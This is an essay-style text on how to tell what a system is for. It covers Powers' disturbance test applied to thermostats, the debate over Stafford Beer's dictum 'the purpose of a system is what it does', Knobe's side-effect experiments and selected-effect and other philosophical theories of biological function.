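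Braithwaite's main idea was *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Nagel also required *persistence*, where the system changes its activity to make up for whatever would otherwise drive it off course. Sommerhoff used the term *directive correlation* for a match between conditions and responses. Under each condition in some range, the system gives the response that produces the outcome, though the same response would miss it under others. For example, keeping a room at 25°C takes a lot of heat on a cold day and little on a mild one, and either amount on the wrong day would miss that temperature.

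The clock that stops at midnight fails these tests. If its owner had wound it less tightly, it would have stopped earlier, and nothing in the clock would have compensated.

Hardly anyone thinks that a ball in a bowl has the goal of being at the bottom, or that a pendulum has the goal of coming to rest. Yet the ball meets the criterion of correcting its own errors, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone nudges it.

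Nagel's answer, which Sommerhoff's work anticipated, was that the disturbance and the response must be independent of each other except for the way the system connects them. In a heated room, any combination of open or closed windows and a running or idle heater is physically possible, and the two are linked only because there is a thermostat. In the bowl, gravity and the slope fix the restoring force for every position of the ball, so displacement and force can't vary independently. If the bowl is round with radius *R* and someone moves a ball of weight *w* a small distance *x* from the bottom, the force pulling it back is about *wx*/*R*.

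One can object that this independence depends on what the observer holds fixed. The ball would have met a different force in a bowl of a different shape, and once the thermostat is connected, the temperature determines what the heater does as strictly as the slope determines the force. I think the objection shows that the condition needs to be stated more practically. Cutting the wire between the thermostat and the heater stops the correction but leaves the room, the window and the heater in place, while the bowl has no such connection to cut.

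The 1943 classification excludes the ball for another reason, which is that its behaviour is passive. Whoever pushes the ball up the side supplies the energy with which it rolls back. The AI researcher Alex Flint later made recovery from disturbance part of a definition of optimisation.

### The disturbance test

The engineer William T. Powers made persistence the basis of an experimental procedure. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes a man driving along a straight road on a gusty day. He moves the steering wheel in an apparently random pattern, while the car stays within a few inches of the same position in its lane. Someone who recorded only the wheel's movements would never guess that they produce a straight path.

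Powers included a short program that simulates the driver. A crosswind of 20 miles per hour pushes the car one foot sideways in each time step, so an unsteered car would be nine feet off course after nine steps. The simulated car drifts 1.3 feet at most, and after nine steps it is half a foot off course, with the wheel turned nearly 10 degrees into the wind. The remaining error keeps the wheel turned.

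The *disturbance test* looks for variables that behave like the car's position. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a variable that the system might be controlling, and find or create an outside influence on it.
2. Work out from physics how much the variable should change if nothing opposes that influence.
3. Measure the actual change. If the system controls the variable, the change should be at least ten times smaller than the prediction.
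4. Find what is opposing the influence, and check that it comes from the system's own action.
5. Prevent the system from sensing the variable, for example by blindfolding a person, and repeat the experiment. If the opposition continues, the system is controlling something else.
6. Find the *reference level*, the value towards which the system's action always tends to return the variable.

The arithmetic behind the third step is simple. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derives the relation

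actual change = unopposed change / (1 − *L*),

where *L* is the loop gain, a measure of how strongly a change in the variable acts back on itself through the system. *L* is negative when the system opposes the change. In experiments in which people used a control stick to steady a bar of light on a screen, Powers typically found a loop gain of at least 30 in size. With *L* = −30, a disturbance that would have moved the bar by 31 millimetres moves it by only one.

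The slope of the bowl opposes the ball's movement, and the ball has no way of sensing its position that anyone could block. The ball might still seem to pass the early steps if the observer predicts its movement as though it were on a flat table.

### Testing the thermostat

The thermostat with the faulty sensor is set to 20°C but keeps the room at 25°C. Suppose it is 10°C outside, the room loses 100 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and the gas heater gives 3,000 watts when it is on. Keeping the room 15 degrees warmer than the outdoors takes 1,500 watts, so the heater runs half the time.

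The observer first opens a window, which raises the heat loss to 150 watts per degree. The observer then closes it and switches on a 1,000-watt electric heater.

| Disturbance | Room temperature if the gas heater still ran half the time | Room temperature with the thermostat working | Average heat from gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25°C | 25°C | 1,500 W |
| Open window | 20°C | About 25°C | 2,250 W |
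| Electric heater | 35°C | About 25°C | 500 W |

The room should have cooled by 5 degrees with the window open and warmed by 10 with the electric heater on, but it stays at about 25°C in both cases. The gas heater opposes both changes, running three-quarters of the time in the first case and a sixth of the time in the second. To check the sensing step, the observer encloses the sensor in a small box that stays at 26°C. The gas heater now remains off whatever happens in the room, and without the electric heater the room cools to 10°C. The thermostat was therefore controlling the temperature, and its reference level was 25°C. The reference level could not have been the owner's 20°C, because the heater warms the room whenever it is at that temperature.

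Gas use fails the test because nothing returns it to its earlier level while a disturbance lasts. It rises by half when the window opens and falls by two-thirds when the electric heater comes on. Powers calls such effects, which don't feed back into the system's operation, "irrelevant side effects". If we take literally Stafford Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does, we have no such reason to exclude gas use from the system's purpose.

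A careless choice of disturbance could still make gas use look like a goal. Suppose the gas pressure drops, so that the heater gives only 2,000 watts when it is on. If it still ran half the time, it would use a third less gas. Instead it runs three-quarters of the time, and its average gas use returns to exactly what it was. The observer can catch the mistake in the sensing step. The thermostat cannot sense gas use, so the correction continues even when the gas meter is covered. Gas use is a means of controlling the temperature.

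How much the heater's output changes also reveals less about the thermostat than it seems to. Any controller that held the room at 25°C would have to supply 2,250 watts with the window open, because the walls and the window determine the heat loss. Powers uses the term "behavioral illusion" for the mistake of reading such a pattern as a fact about the system's inner workings. His example is a bird that turns its head to follow an insect. The head's movements match the insect's precisely because of the geometry of vision, and a bird with quite different nerves would show the same match.

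In the very cold week the test needs more care. With −15°C outside, the heater runs all the time but warms the room only to 15°C. If the observer opens the window, the room drops to 5°C, just as it would with no thermostat. An observer who stopped there would conclude that the system controls nothing. But suppose the observer closes the window and adds 2,000 watts of electric heating. The room would reach 35°C if the gas heater kept running, but it stops at 25°C because the thermostat starts switching the gas heater off. The right disturbance can therefore reveal a goal that the system is failing to reach, though not if the gas valve has jammed open, because the thermostat can then no longer respond.

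Windows and heaters change the temperature at the sensor along with the rest of the room, so they can't show which of the two the thermostat controls. But if a candle warms the sensor by 3 degrees and has almost no effect on the room, the thermostat lets the room cool to 22°C and does nothing to bring it back. This shows that the thermostat holds the sensor at 25°C, and with it the faulty reading at 20. The room stays at 25°C only as long as nothing warms or cools the sensor separately. Powers says that control systems in general control what they sense. He identifies a goal with a *reference signal*, an internal standard for what the system senses, and thinks that the goal concerns the outside world only indirectly.

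The test works best on things that a system keeps steady, and Powers extends it to variables that a system moves in a regular pattern despite disturbances. The test is less suited to actions that end before the system can correct them. If someone moves a frog after a snake has begun to strike, the snake misses and shows no sign of correcting for the change. The observer has to move the frog before each of several strikes and see whether the snake's aim changes with it.

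## Stafford Beer's dictum and the objections to it

An engineer can find out what a thermostat controls by opening a window and watching the heater. Such a test is harder to run on a company or a ministry, whose leaders usually have an official account of what it is for. Stafford Beer gave managers a rule for such cases: the purpose of a system is what it does. His field was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. The engineer Bill Livingston says he heard Beer use the phrase in a 1986 speech, found it awkward and shortened it to POSIWID.

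Beer's dictum is sound advice about where to start looking, but it is false as a definition of purpose because it doesn't allow for failure or side effects. Much of the disagreement over it comes from people defending the advice against an attack on the definition.

### What Beer and Meadows wrote

Beer published the dictum in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). In his introduction, he treats the concept of a system as a tool for managers that turns out to be hard to define, and explains that the first chapter offers mental exercises to loosen rigid attitudes. Harish Jose quotes the central passage in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*. In that passage, Beer writes that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions" and so from the resulting state. He adds that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do.

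Two of Beer's examples were his own complaints. A car company supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that his car would need a different part before his garage could finish the first repair. He guessed that for the company this might be a system for minimising the money tied up in spare parts, but for him it was a system for not supplying them. Beer lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to take a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the purpose of the diesel train was to prevent him from working or smoking on the journey.

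Beer acknowledged that these conclusions might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer".

In October 2001, Beer returned to the dictum in a speech at the University of Valladolid in Spain, which had given him an honorary doctorate. The speech was published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). Beer says in it that the dictum stands for "bald fact", which he calls "a better starting point in seeking understanding" than assumptions about good intentions, expectations, moral judgement or ignorance of the circumstances. Gordon Brander's essay *POSIWID* (2026) opens with these lines.

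Beer's remarks of 1979 and 2001 seem to conflict, since a purpose that an observer imputes to a system is hardly a bald fact about it. They are consistent if the bald fact is what the system does and the purpose is what an observer infers from it. This is probably the fairest interpretation of Beer, although the dictum, taken literally, makes the much stronger claim that a system's purpose is what it does.

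The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows gave a more careful version in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). She wrote that "purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals", and advised watching a system for a while before deducing its purpose. In her example, a frog turns right, then left, then round, catching a fly each time. Its purpose has to do with catching flies, not with turning in any particular direction. She also thought that if a government proclaims an interest in protecting the environment but puts little money or effort into it, environmental protection is not the government's purpose.

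Meadows's frog is better evidence of a purpose than Beer's diesel train, because the frog gets the same result by doing something different each time. Her government example also differs from Beer's remark about consistent failure. She judges the government by its spending and effort, not by whether the rivers are clean, so a government that tried hard and failed could still have the purpose it proclaimed.

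### Five readings

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the dictum in 2025, and many of his readers replied that he had misunderstood it. His second post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025), lists nine meanings they gave it. The most defensible of these, together with Beer's own remarks, reduce to five claims. The table applies each claim to one of Alexander's examples, a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients.

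| Reading | Claim | Applied to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A system's purpose is the same thing as its effects | Its purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients and lose the rest |
| Exclusion | A system can't have a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve | Its purpose is not to cure everyone |
| Evidence | Effects are the best place to start looking for a purpose | Begin with what happens to patients, and treat the mission statement as a claim to check |
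| Acceptance | People who know about an effect and don't correct it accept it | If managers know of avoidable deaths and change nothing, they accept those deaths |
| Observer | A system has a purpose only relative to someone who observes it | Patients, staff and suppliers may each see a different purpose |

Identity and exclusion fail. Evidence survives, and acceptance and observer survive with conditions that their supporters often leave out.

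Livingston defends the identity reading, which says that a system's purpose is, by definition, what it does. He reports that neither he nor any of the thousands of people who have adopted the concept has ever found a counterexample. But none is possible if the dictum is a definition, because every result then counts as the purpose, including results that everyone involved was trying to prevent.

### The premises behind the dictum

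Beer did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks and those of his defenders suggest one:

1. What a system's designers and operators say or want does not settle its purpose.
2. Nothing that a system consistently fails to bring about is its purpose.
3. Everything that a system regularly brings about is part of its purpose, provided that the people who run it know about the effect and let it continue.
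4. Therefore a system's purpose is what it regularly and knowingly does.

The premise about intent rules out a rival answer. The other two premises nearly establish the conclusion, because one excludes from a system's purpose whatever the system fails to achieve and the other includes whatever it does achieve.

**Intent.** Designers and operators often disagree about what a system is for. In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy (2025) points out that an institution's founders may have had a different vision from its present leaders, while its staff pursue promotion, reform or a quiet life. Averaging these aims might produce one that nobody holds. Intent can fail to settle a system's purpose even when the system has only one owner, as the thermostat with the faulty sensor showed.

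It doesn't follow that an observer should ignore what people say. Alexander gives the example of President Biden's ban on sending advanced chips to China. An observer who looked only at the ban could not tell whether Biden wanted to slow down Chinese AI, save Chinese buyers from an inferior product or keep them from playing video games. We can be confident that he wanted to slow down Chinese AI, because we know what the administration said, who lobbied it and how people in foreign policy think. This premise is true, but it supports only the modest conclusion that observers should weigh statements of intent along with other evidence.

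Alexander's most damaging counterexample is Iran's intelligence agency, which consistently fails to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that the agency's purpose is to prevent this will expect it to interview security staff, look for spies among them and try to intercept Israeli communications. Someone who can't assume this, Alexander says, will have to wonder whether the agency might take up gardening or ballet dancing. Knowing the official purpose lets observers predict what the agency will do, even though the agency doesn't achieve that purpose.

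A defender of the dictum could reply that interviewing staff and intercepting messages are also things the agency does. That is true, but it shows that "what it does" is ambiguous. If it means outcomes, the agency's purpose is to let Israeli spies in. If it means all the agency's behaviour, including how it reacts when it finds a spy, the evidence supports the official purpose. But then the dictum no longer excludes purposes that a system fails to achieve. In the passage, Beer mentions both a system's actions and the resulting state, but he doesn't explain what to conclude when they suggest different purposes.

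The same ambiguity affects Alexander's example of the Ukrainian military, stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia. Two armies, each trying to win, together produced the stalemate, and nobody could read it as either army's purpose. Alexander notes that the problem is plainer in wars with a winner. If an army's purpose were its result, every such war between two countries would happen to pit an army whose purpose was to win against one whose purpose was to lose.

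Some of Alexander's readers said that the cancer hospital's purpose really is to cure two-thirds of its patients. One of them, Joost de Wit, argued that someone has designed it to cure exactly 66%, given its budget, its doctors and the approved medicines. In reply, Alexander predicts that if someone proposed a cheap and easy way to raise the cure rate, the hospital would eventually adopt it. He also predicts that if the rate was about to reach 70%, the hospital would immediately fire anyone who suggested bringing it back to 66% by getting Dr Smith to relapse into alcoholism.

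The hospital opposes a fall in its cure rate but not a rise, so by the disturbance test, 66% is the rate it manages to reach rather than a reference level.

The premise about failure is therefore false, so the exclusion reading fails. But persistent failure does count against a supposed purpose when the system does not respond to it. If a hospital never measured its cure rate and ignored every new treatment, an observer would have good reason to doubt that it was trying to cure people.

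New York's bus system carries passengers and emits carbon dioxide, four billion pounds of it by Alexander's figure. Its managers know this and run the buses anyway. A reader who signs as Ersatz inferred that the emissions are as much a part of the system's purpose as the journeys, because the emissions were taken into account and the system as a whole was still judged worthwhile.

Alexander responds by imagining a New York carbon dioxide department, whose task is to emit as much of the gas as it can. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its network of pipes, so it also provides transport. Both organisations then provide transport and emit carbon dioxide, and we could suppose that the managers of each know about both effects. Yet the two obviously differ in their aims, and anyone who counts every known effect as a purpose cannot express that difference. A list of how many people each organisation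 carries, how much gas it emits and how many ants it crushes would not show which of these it aims to do.

The premise about known effects is mistaken because tolerating an effect is not the same as aiming at it. Without that premise, only Livingston's definition supports the identity reading.

These cases are consistent with starting from behaviour. The best reasons for believing the official account of the hospital and the intelligence agency were facts about how they behave, or would behave, when something changes. The evidence reading holds as long as observers consider responses and attempts as well as final results.

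### Structure or difficulty?

Reddy concedes that the dictum gives poor answers for the hospital and the army, but argues that it gives good ones elsewhere. He says observers should ask whether a bad result comes from how the system is set up or from the difficulty of its task. Cancer is hard to cure, and the Ukrainian military could not change much about itself to break the stalemate. But if an army did not adopt a reform that would massively increase its chances, one could reasonably wonder whether military success was its real purpose. In practice, it might exist to give status to certain elites.

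Reddy's main example is the Civil Service. He thinks it would be absurd to say that its purpose is to drive through rapid and innovative change, even if civil servants see themselves that way, because it gives people incentives to be cautious and slow. Reddy comes close to amending the dictum to "the purpose of a system is what it rewards".

This is an improvement because it allows a system to fail at its purpose, and it focuses on whether a different structure would have produced a different result, which an observer can investigate. However, it has three weaknesses.

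An effect can come from a system's structure without being its purpose. Suppose a payroll program contains an error that underpays everyone by a pound. No one would say that the program is for underpaying people, even though the error is easy to fix. The Civil Service may be a similar case. Perhaps it rewards officials for avoiding mistakes, and its slowness is only a side effect of careful checking. To tell, one would have to know whether officials would still decide slowly if deciding quickly carried no added risk of blame.

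Whether we attribute an outcome to structure or to difficulty also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Alexander makes this point about de Wit's hospital. A hospital with more money might cure more people, but insurers won't pay more and donors won't give more, so for the hospital the budget is part of the difficulty. The official in charge of American health care also depends on a budget that Congress and the president set. Only the country as a whole can choose how much to spend on cancer, and if it put everything into cancer hospitals, it would have collapsing bridges and no defence. The same deaths are therefore due to difficulty or to structure depending on whether we are discussing the hospital or the United States.

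Some failures come from neither. Alexander says British intelligence agencies did badly against communism in the 1940s and 1950s partly because many of their staff, including some leaders, were Soviet spies. Results improved when other people replaced the spies.

Alexander and Reddy also disagree about words. Alexander thinks that "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms, so one can say that the Civil Service has the goal of rapid change and that bad incentives prevent it. Reddy replies that goals belong to individuals, who have mental states, while purposes belong to systems. But he takes his definitions of behaviour and function from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who spoke of a torpedo's goal. Reddy uses "purpose" to mean the role a system plays among other systems, the problems it solves and hence the implicit justification for its continued existence. That is nearer to a function than to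 a goal, and a system can have a function without steering towards it. Using separate words for functions and goals removes part of the disagreement.

### When tolerating an effect means accepting it

Reddy's question also helps in judging the acceptance reading. Rob, one of Alexander's readers, defended the dictum as a reply that a management consultant like Beer could give to clients who protect a failing system by repeating what it was meant to achieve. In Rob's view, people who keep a system going after they know its results have tacitly accepted them. He cited a joke about a man whose outdoor cats kept getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, the man got another cat from the shelter, until a neighbour remarked that he seemed to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

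The man in the joke does accept the deaths of his cats, in a sense that matters for blame. He knows what will happen, he could keep the next cat indoors, and the decision is his. It is unfair to say that someone accepts an outcome if any of these conditions is missing. For example, the doctors at the cancer hospital know that a third of their patients will die, but they can't prevent those deaths.

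People most often forget the condition about who decides. Alexander describes groups in San Francisco that try to build shelters for homeless people and others that fight, on grounds of rights, to stop the police from forcing anyone into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, and homelessness persists. Each group is doing roughly what it claims to do, and no one has decided to accept that outcome, even though an observer who treats them all as one system could say that it knowingly preserves homelessness. In Alexander's similar example about house prices, a government bureau for affordable housing may make homes slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, while environmental rules, investors and residents who like quiet suburbs push prices up.

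Alexander criticizes the dictum but accepts part of this reading. He agrees that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it alone, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. He objects that the dictum presents this as the only possible explanation. He lists several explanations, including hard problems that involve trade-offs and special interests that have perverted a system's original aim, and says that some combination of them usually applies.

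Only people who could have acted otherwise can accept an effect, but accepting it does not make it their goal. For example, the man with the cats would not start buying food for the coyotes if they moved away.

### Telling an end from a foreseen side effect

The disturbance test can distinguish an end from a foreseen side effect, even when the two are equally regular and equally well known. If something blocks an effect and the system acts to restore it, the effect is an end or a means to one. Otherwise it is a side effect. The test easily distinguishes Alexander's two New York organisations.

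| What changes | Bus system | Carbon dioxide department |
|---|---|---|
| The emissions stop but people still get about | Runs as before | Looks for another way to emit carbon dioxide |
| People can no longer get about but the emissions continue | Looks for another way to carry people | Runs as before |

The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a similar test in a comment that Alexander reprints. She took it from the principle of double effect, which Catholic moral thinkers apply to acts with both a good and a bad effect, such as delivering a baby too early to survive because an infection would otherwise kill the mother. Among other things, the principle requires that the person intend the good effect and not intend the bad one as either an end or a means. For systems, Sargeant asks whether the system would readily switch to doing the good without the bad. She thinks that the cancer hospital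 would, and that American environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act would not.

Alexander liked this test but worried that "if the system could switch" has no clear meaning when the people in a system disagree. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, staff and donors might all favour the change while the chief executive opposed it. Alexander asks what the charity's purpose would be in that case.

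Asking about restoration avoids some of this difficulty, because it concerns what the organisation does after the change rather than what its members would vote for. If a regulator caps the chief executive's salary, and a housing allowance and a consultancy fee soon make up the difference, the charity is steering towards that level of pay, whichever faction arranged it. If a bank stops the charity's payments to poor families, and the charity finds another bank within a week, it is also steering towards helping those families. An organisation can have two goals, and it often acquires them through a compromise between factions.

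The observer still has to separate ends from means, since systems restore both when they are disrupted. If a supplier stopped delivering diesel, the managers of a bus system would look for another supplier, even though buying diesel isn't the system's purpose. To tell whether an effect is only a means, the observer has to achieve the suspected end in another way, block the effect again, and see whether the system restores it. Once a city has electric buses that run just as well, nobody tries to get the diesel deliveries back.

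This answers an argument that Alexander reprints from Jared Peterson, who quoted Meadows in the dictum's defence. Peterson suggested that modern capitalism can coherently have the purpose of changing the climate, although nobody intends it, because the system adapts and carries on when people oppose it. The economy does resist many attempts to cut emissions, but it does so by restoring the supply of energy. If clean energy were just as cheap and convenient, most of the economy would have no reason to bring the emissions back, though companies that sell coal and oil might try to protect their sales. This suggests that the emissions are a by-product of how the economy gets its energy.

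The test also explains why the observer reading is partly right. Jose (2022), in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or…*, holds that observers select the variables that make up a system and also assign its purpose. Observers do choose the system's boundary and which effect to ask about, but once they have chosen, some of their attributions fit the system's responses and others don't.

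Beer's own examples illustrate this. If he guessed right about the car company, managers who found spare parts piling up in the repair shops would act to reduce the stock, which would support the view that the system exists to save capital. If the system were instead for not supplying spare parts, as he also described it, the company would intervene when his garage happened to have the right part, which is hard to believe. On the railway, if the diesel train had had a quiet smoking carriage, nobody would have removed it to keep Beer from working, so his annoyance was a side effect.

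Organisations sometimes pursue goals that neither their founders nor their critics named. Several of Alexander's readers believed that a body set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. Alexander replies by asking whether there would be fewer fires without a fire department. This is a good answer to the claim that such bodies do more harm than good, but a body could reduce a problem overall and still resist the one reform that would end it.

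The American charity now known as the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and paid for much of the research behind the 1955 vaccine. With that problem solved, the charity did nothing to bring polio back, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. So it had not been maintaining the polio epidemics, though it was perhaps maintaining its own existence.

Brander argues that selection pressure turns a system into an evolved system whose purpose is to survive and propagate, whatever its designer intended, because a system that doesn't put its own survival first soon disappears. On this view, the purpose of wheat is to make more wheat, and the grain that people eat is a by-product. But a system may survive without trying to, because other people find it useful. Brander himself says that "purpose" isn't quite the right word, and that things continue because they do things that can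 continue, which he admits is a tautology. The March of Dimes is better evidence than this general argument, because the charity lost its original reason to exist and found another.

In practice, observers cannot block a ministry's effects at will, so they have to wait for a strike, a budget cut or a new law and then find out how the ministry responded. They should look for attempts as well as successes, since a weak system may be unable to restore what it has lost. The Iranian agency would fail a test of whether it keeps Israeli spies out, but would pass a test of whether it hunts for them after a breach.

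### Why harmful effects look like purposes

In political arguments, people seldom apply the dictum to effects they welcome. Alexander noticed that one of his correspondents inferred from the number of people in American prisons that the justice system is working as some people want it to, at the expense of people of colour. Someone on social media had inferred from light sentences that the purpose of the same system is to get people raped and murdered. Each treated the effect they most disliked as the system's aim.

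A well-known experiment suggests one reason for this. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described asking 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits. In one story he adds that it will also harm the environment, and in the other that it will also help the environment. In both stories the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment, that he wants to make as much profit as he can, and that they should start the programme. They do, and the environment is harmed in the first story and helped in the second.

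Knobe then asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed, or helped, the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he had, compared with only 23% of those who read about the benefit. The stories differ only in whether the side effect was good or bad.

Knobe found the same pattern with 42 other people and a story about an army lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. In one version, the lieutenant knows the move will take the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. He doesn't care either way. When soldiers died, 77% said he had brought this about intentionally, compared with 30% when the move saved them. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, confirmed the difference in the chairman story.

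Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Knobe concluded that moral judgements are part of how people ordinarily decide whether an act is intentional, while others think the wish to blame someone distorts a judgement that should be neutral. The experiments also concerned individuals, not organisations, and participants judged whether an effect was intentional, which is not quite the same as judging whether it was the purpose. A person can say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and still agree that his purpose was profit.

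The results are still a reason for caution with the dictum, because an observer who infers "that is what it's for" from "they did it knowingly" will do so more easily when the effect is harmful. Asking whether the chairman would try to restore the effect if it disappeared gives the same answer in both of Knobe's stories. If engineers found a way to run the programme with the same profits and no effect on the environment, the chairman, by his own account, would do nothing to bring back either the harm or the benefit.

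## Function as the effect a thing was selected for

A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping blood, which is why a surgeon calls it diseased. Its present behaviour doesn't show this function, because a stopped heart neither pumps nor does anything to start pumping again. Philosophers who want to explain such cases usually identify a thing's function with its *selected effect*, the past effect that explains why things of its kind have survived or multiplied. Nobody needs to have intended that effect, just as nobody intended hearts, and the thing need not produce it now.

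### Wright's formula

The American philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its modern form in a 1973 article. He proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are consequences of its being there, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the sound made no difference. Under Wright's formula, pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect.

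Godfrey-Smith (1993) observed in *Functions* that much of the later debate has refined Wright's idea. Wright's original wording counts too many effects as functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips a pole and gets an electric shock that stops him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding it because the current flows. Wright's formula therefore implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity through his body. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added a requirement that the consequence be a "virtue", which in biology means that it must be adaptive.

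The formula also excludes too much. A heart that can't pump doesn't have pumping as a consequence, so it fails the first condition. By the formula, pumping is then not its function, and it can't count as malfunctioning when it doesn't pump. The second condition is puzzling too, because an embryo's heart forms before it has pumped anything. If pumping explains why that heart is there, the pumping must have been done by earlier hearts.

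### How a thing can malfunction

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a heart's function partly by what earlier hearts did. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) says that, roughly, a thing has the "proper function" of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gives a narrower definition for the organs of living things. An organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped an animal's ancestors pass on their genes and that led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ.

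Both definitions drop Wright's requirement that the thing itself produce the effect. The philosopher Justin Garson compares having a function to being someone's sibling, because both depend on history. Whether a heart can pump depends on its present condition, but a diseased heart that fails to pump still has that function because it descends from hearts that pumped. Millikan points out that in some species most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, but they are still mating displays.

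Millikan also argues that no account based on present behaviour can deal properly with failure. An account that says a mouse has the goal of escaping from cats if it tends to escape from them under normal conditions must also say which conditions are normal. These differ between species, since being under water is normal for a shark, but a mouse under water doesn't run from cats. They also can't be the average conditions. In Millikan's example, if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average condition for a mouse would be a vacuum, and the remaining mouse would mainly tend to explode under "normal" conditions. She concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which mice's tendencies helped them survive in the past.

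The same question arises for the disturbance test. A thermostat at the bottom of a swimming pool restores nothing, but no engineer would take this as evidence about its goal. Millikan's argument is a good reason to consult a system's history when choosing test conditions. She also holds that the history gives the system its goal, but that doesn't follow. She regards feedback as a reliable sign of purpose, distinct from purpose itself, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acidity.

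Critics objected that William Harvey worked out what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, before anyone knew of natural selection. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions turn out to be, not what people mean by "function". Chemists likewise discovered that water is H₂O long after people began talking about water. Neander instead says that the theory does analyse a concept, the one modern biologists use. Millikan's reply has larger consequences because it allows ordinary speakers to be wrong about which things have functions.

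### Accounts that need no history

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thinks it is a mistake to expect a function to explain why a thing is there. Scientists mostly cite functions, he argues, to explain how a larger system manages to do something. On an assembly line, each worker can do many things, but a worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. More exactly, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do G, if

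- *x* can do F in *s*, and
- the analysis adequately explains how *s* can do G, partly by citing the fact that *x* can do F.

For Cummins, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. He admits that one could also analyse how the system produces its throbbing noise, in which case the heart's role is to set the tempo. He dismisses this analysis as pointless because both the parts and the whole make noises, which leaves little to explain. An analysis is worth more when it shows how simple abilities add up to a sophisticated one of a different kind. He admits that this is a matter of degree, so his account blurs the line between functions and side effects. It also allows a thing to have a function without having a purpose. Millikan notes that clouds arguably have the function of making rain in an analysis of the water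 cycle, though clouds aren't for anything.

Cummins argues against the appeal to selection using the example of the contractile vacuole, a tiny organ that single-celled freshwater animals use to get rid of excess water. Some marine species have the organ but no excess water, and its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in the freshwater and marine species. He says that mutation produces a genetic plan regardless of what the resulting organ will do, and that natural selection only eliminates the bad plans.

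This is right about how an organ first arises, but weeding out is enough for the theory. Garson holds that a statement of function explains why a trait has its current frequency in a population. For example, zebras have stripes because biting flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones. The marine species are a harder case. Their vacuoles may be left over from ancestors that needed them, unless the vacuoles have done something else for these species.

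A third group of philosophers ties function to self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama (2025) defend this *organisational account* in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A living thing uses energy to keep rebuilding its own parts, and the parts depend on one another. The heart's function is to pump, rather than to make a thumping sound, because the liver, the lungs and the veins rely on its pumping to keep themselves and the whole body going, and no organ relies on the sound. The account also gives a standard for how fast the heart should pump, since the other organs need more blood at some times than at others.

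Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that standards of success and failure come from a whole network of habits that depend on one another. They also require goal-directed behaviour to start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or change strategy along the way, and stop for a suitable reason, such as success or a sensible decision to give up.

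The organisational account has trouble with reproduction. Some species of salmon die as a result of spawning, so their sex organs work against their survival. Cummins used this example against an earlier theory based on health and survival, but it applies here as well. Defenders of the organisational account have replied that parents and offspring together form one organisation that maintains itself across generations. This lets the salmon's sex organs have a function, but it gives up the account's main attraction, which was that an organ's function depended only on the organism that has it.

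### A diseased heart, a new trait and Swampman

The three accounts agree about an ordinary healthy heart. They disagree about less ordinary cases.

| Case | Selected effect | Cummins | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart too diseased to pump | It is for pumping, and malfunctions | It does not have the function of pumping | It is for pumping, if the rest of the body still relies on it |
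| A useful mutation in the first animal to have it | No function yet | A function at once | A function once the animal relies on it |
| The heart of Swampman, an accidental copy of a man | No function | It is for pumping | It is for pumping |

The organisational account's answer about the diseased heart holds only if the body still relies on the heart. If surgeons connect the patient to an artificial pump, the liver and lungs rely on the machine, and nothing relies on the heart. A defender would then have to say either that the heart has lost its function or that the body relies on hearts in general. On the selected-effect account, the heart has the same function whether or not the patient is connected to the machine.

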